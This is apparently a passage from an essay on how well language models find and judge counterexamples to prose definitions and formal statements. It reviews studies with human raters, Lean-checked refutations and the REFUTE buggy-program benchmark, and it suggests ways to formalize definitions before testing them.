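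| | Rater accepted | Rater rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus accepted** | 84 | 96 |
| **Opus rejected** | 12 | 108 |

The raters therefore agreed with 47% of Opus's acceptances and 90% of its rejections. They rejected 68% of all the counterexamples, so they would have agreed with about 68% of Opus's rejections even if it had chosen them at random. Still, the counterexamples that Opus rejects are probably not worth much time, but a person needs to read the ones it accepts.

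The human raters also disagreed with one another. Cohen's κ measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each rater. Opus agreed with the raters at least as well as they agreed with each other, but it was much more lenient.

One definition of accusing someone was, roughly, saying that they did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted it, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one replied that the definition was ambiguous. If leaving the milk out is wrong, the mother has said that the child did something wrong, but she hasn't said *that it was wrong*.

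### From poker to make-believe

One chain began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five raters and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game when a player is miserable. The repaired definition apparently required rules, because the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted this too, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Game theorists are an odd choice of authority, because the games they study have specified moves and payoffs. Four of the five raters said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible that it is.

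The poker repair is the opposite of monster-barring, because the model changed the definition to include poker, whereas Delta would have insisted that a miserable professional isn't really playing a game. The four raters who excluded make-believe seem closer to Delta when he rejected the hollow cube, except that they had no theorem to protect. Whether they were right depends on what the definition is for, since a psychologist who studies play might well want to include make-believe.

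In that case people disagreed about the concept, but in another the model misjudged what the definition implied. The definition required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the model offered a rural family whose nearest neighbour lived two miles away. The raters and Opus rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

### Longer definitions, but not better ones

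The average definition grew from 11 words to 95 in the 50-round chains. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds but no more accurate after that, and its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The extra length is itself a fault by Weatherson's test of simplicity.

The later definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases, despite the instructions. This is exception-barring of the kind Lhuilier practised. Lemma-incorporation wasn't available because there was no proof to show which conditions mattered.

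The models also revised the definition after every counterexample, valid or not. As judge, Opus rejected 64% of the counterexamples in its own chains and 79% of those it sampled from the mixed chains, so most revisions probably responded to a flaw that didn't exist. The models repeatedly added and removed some requirements. In the chains defining "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

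Valid counterexamples may have become rarer partly because better definitions have fewer flaws. But the definitions soon stopped improving by Opus's own ratings, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence about the definitions is weaker than the evidence about the counterexamples, because only Opus rated the definitions. Drucker and Mahowald also had no human players for comparison, so philosophers might do no better in 50 quick rounds. All the models are older than Claude Opus 5, which refuted the stronger conjecture about natural latents. That conjecture was already an inequality, so readers could check the answer by calculation. The paper's concepts are mostly everyday ones, such as *weed* and *sandwich*, and the closest to agent theory are *to know* and *to decide*. Only 22% of the counterexamples to Opus's definitions of deciding were valid, compared with 55% for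 *neighbour*.

### Counterexamples that Lean can check

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to refute statements written in Lean. One model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other writes a Lean proof that it refutes the statement.

The training required many false statements, so Li and colleagues made them from true ones. They took theorems that already had proofs, removed any hypothesis that the proof didn't use, and then removed one that it did use. One theorem concerns a sequence of integers in which, from the fifth term onwards, x(n) = x(n−1) − x(n−2) + x(n−3) − x(n−4). The theorem states that if x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) ≠ 420, then x(14) ≠ 523. This is true because the rule gives x(14) = x(13) + 103. Without the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420, the statement is false, and a sequence with x(13)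 = 420 is a counterexample.

Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 problems this way. Some may have no solution, because a theorem can remain true without a hypothesis that one of its proofs used.

Li and colleagues had the models attempt the problems, then retrained them on the attempts that Lean accepted. Hard problems may have no successful attempts, so the researchers also rewarded proofs that the proposed object violates the dropped hypothesis. Every counterexample must violate it, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. Full refutations had a weight of 0.8 and these easier proofs a weight of 0.2. With both rewards, the models solved about 49% of the held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% when only full refutations counted.

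The sequence example also shows how easily a formal target can be misstated. A counterexample must violate the conclusion, so x(14) has to be 523. An earlier draft of the paper instead required x(14) ≠ 523 and labelled as correct an answer with x(14) = 0, which agrees with the theorem. The corrected version fixes the example, but its general formula still requires an object for which the remaining hypotheses *imply* the conclusion. Any object that violates one of those hypotheses satisfies that formula trivially. The paper doesn't report retraining the models, so if the training problems contained the same mistake, the 49% is weak evidence that they can find counterexamples.

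Three other tests didn't use dropped hypotheses, so this doubt applies less to them. The table gives the number of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Test | Problems | Best existing model | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 |
| Steps from attempted proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 |
| Unprovable Lean translations of known problems | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 |

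The tests contain some errors, so a perfect score may be impossible. But the trained models refuted only about 6% of the faulty translations on the first attempt and about 10% in nine attempts, so they would have missed most misstatements of that kind.

The improvement came mainly from better proofs. The untrained pair solved 14.1% of the textbook claims. Training only the model that proposes objects raised this to 15.2%, while training only the prover raised it to 19.1%. The prover sometimes ignored the proposed object, which may hide part of the benefit of better proposals. Still, this is weak evidence that the training made a model better at thinking of counterexamples, which is what someone testing a prose definition needs.

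### Inputs that break a program

Running a program is another mechanical way to check a counterexample. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site. A model sees a problem and an incorrect program, and has to produce an allowed input for which the program gives the wrong answer. A script checks that the input is allowed, and a correct program supplies the right answer. Sinha and colleagues left out programs that simple random tests could break.

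The best model in February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs, although judging by its competition rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Its success rate rose only to 9.3% when it also saw a correct program. By analogy, someone who knows the correct definition may still struggle to find a counterexample to a flawed one.

Newer models seem much better at similar tasks, although the available figures aren't directly comparable. In a second-hand account of a study, Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes in a blog post how OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, examined 20,375 programs from the competition site AtCoder and found 589 certified bugs. On 41 Codeforces problems published after the models' training, the best agent caught 95.2% of confirmed bugs with fewer than 50 inputs. But random inputs caught only 10.9 percentage points fewer, so many of these bugs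 were the easy-to-find kind that REFUTE excluded.

### What to make precise first

A mechanical check discards bad counterexamples before anyone changes a definition because of them. Formalizing only part of a prose definition may be enough to get much of this benefit.

Suppose someone proposes that a proxy reward is safe if improving it never makes the designer worse off. The courier's proxy, which counts only trips from A to B, is safe if only deterministic policies are considered, but unsafe if policies may be random. It is safe again if "improving" means adopting the best policy for the proxy and "worse off" means worse than under a base policy that switches half the time. Until someone settles these points, a model that offers this proxy as a counterexample and a critic who rejects it may just be interpreting the definition differently.

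The first parts to formalize are therefore the range of objects the definition covers and its comparison words, such as "never", "worse" or "much shorter". A program can then often work out what the definition implies for a proposed case, which prevents mistakes like the one about neighbours. The intended notion should stay informal at this stage, because the aim is to test whether the definition fits it. People could judge each case before they see the definition, so that they aren't tempted to defend it.

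*CRAFT*, a 2026 workflow for claims about machine learning and optimization, similarly combines prose and computation. A language model evaluates a claim in ordinary language, then a program searches for a concrete counterexample and returns the result to the model. The program also checks any repaired claim. On a test of 50 claims, the workflow raised one small model's accuracy from 78% to 94%.

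It also helps to record how well each counterexample has been confirmed. *Lean Disprove* presents a command for coding agents that reports a refutation only if Lean accepts it. The command reports any candidate it can't certify as uncertified, and if it finds no candidate, it reports the search as inconclusive. For a prose definition, researchers could list unconfirmed cases separately and revise the definition only after people have accepted a case.

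Drucker and Mahowald's results also suggest asking for several independent counterexamples to the original definition instead of running one long chain. Opus's first counterexamples were valid much more often than its later ones. A person who sees several counterexamples together may also notice that they have a common cause, while a model would patch the exceptions one at a time.
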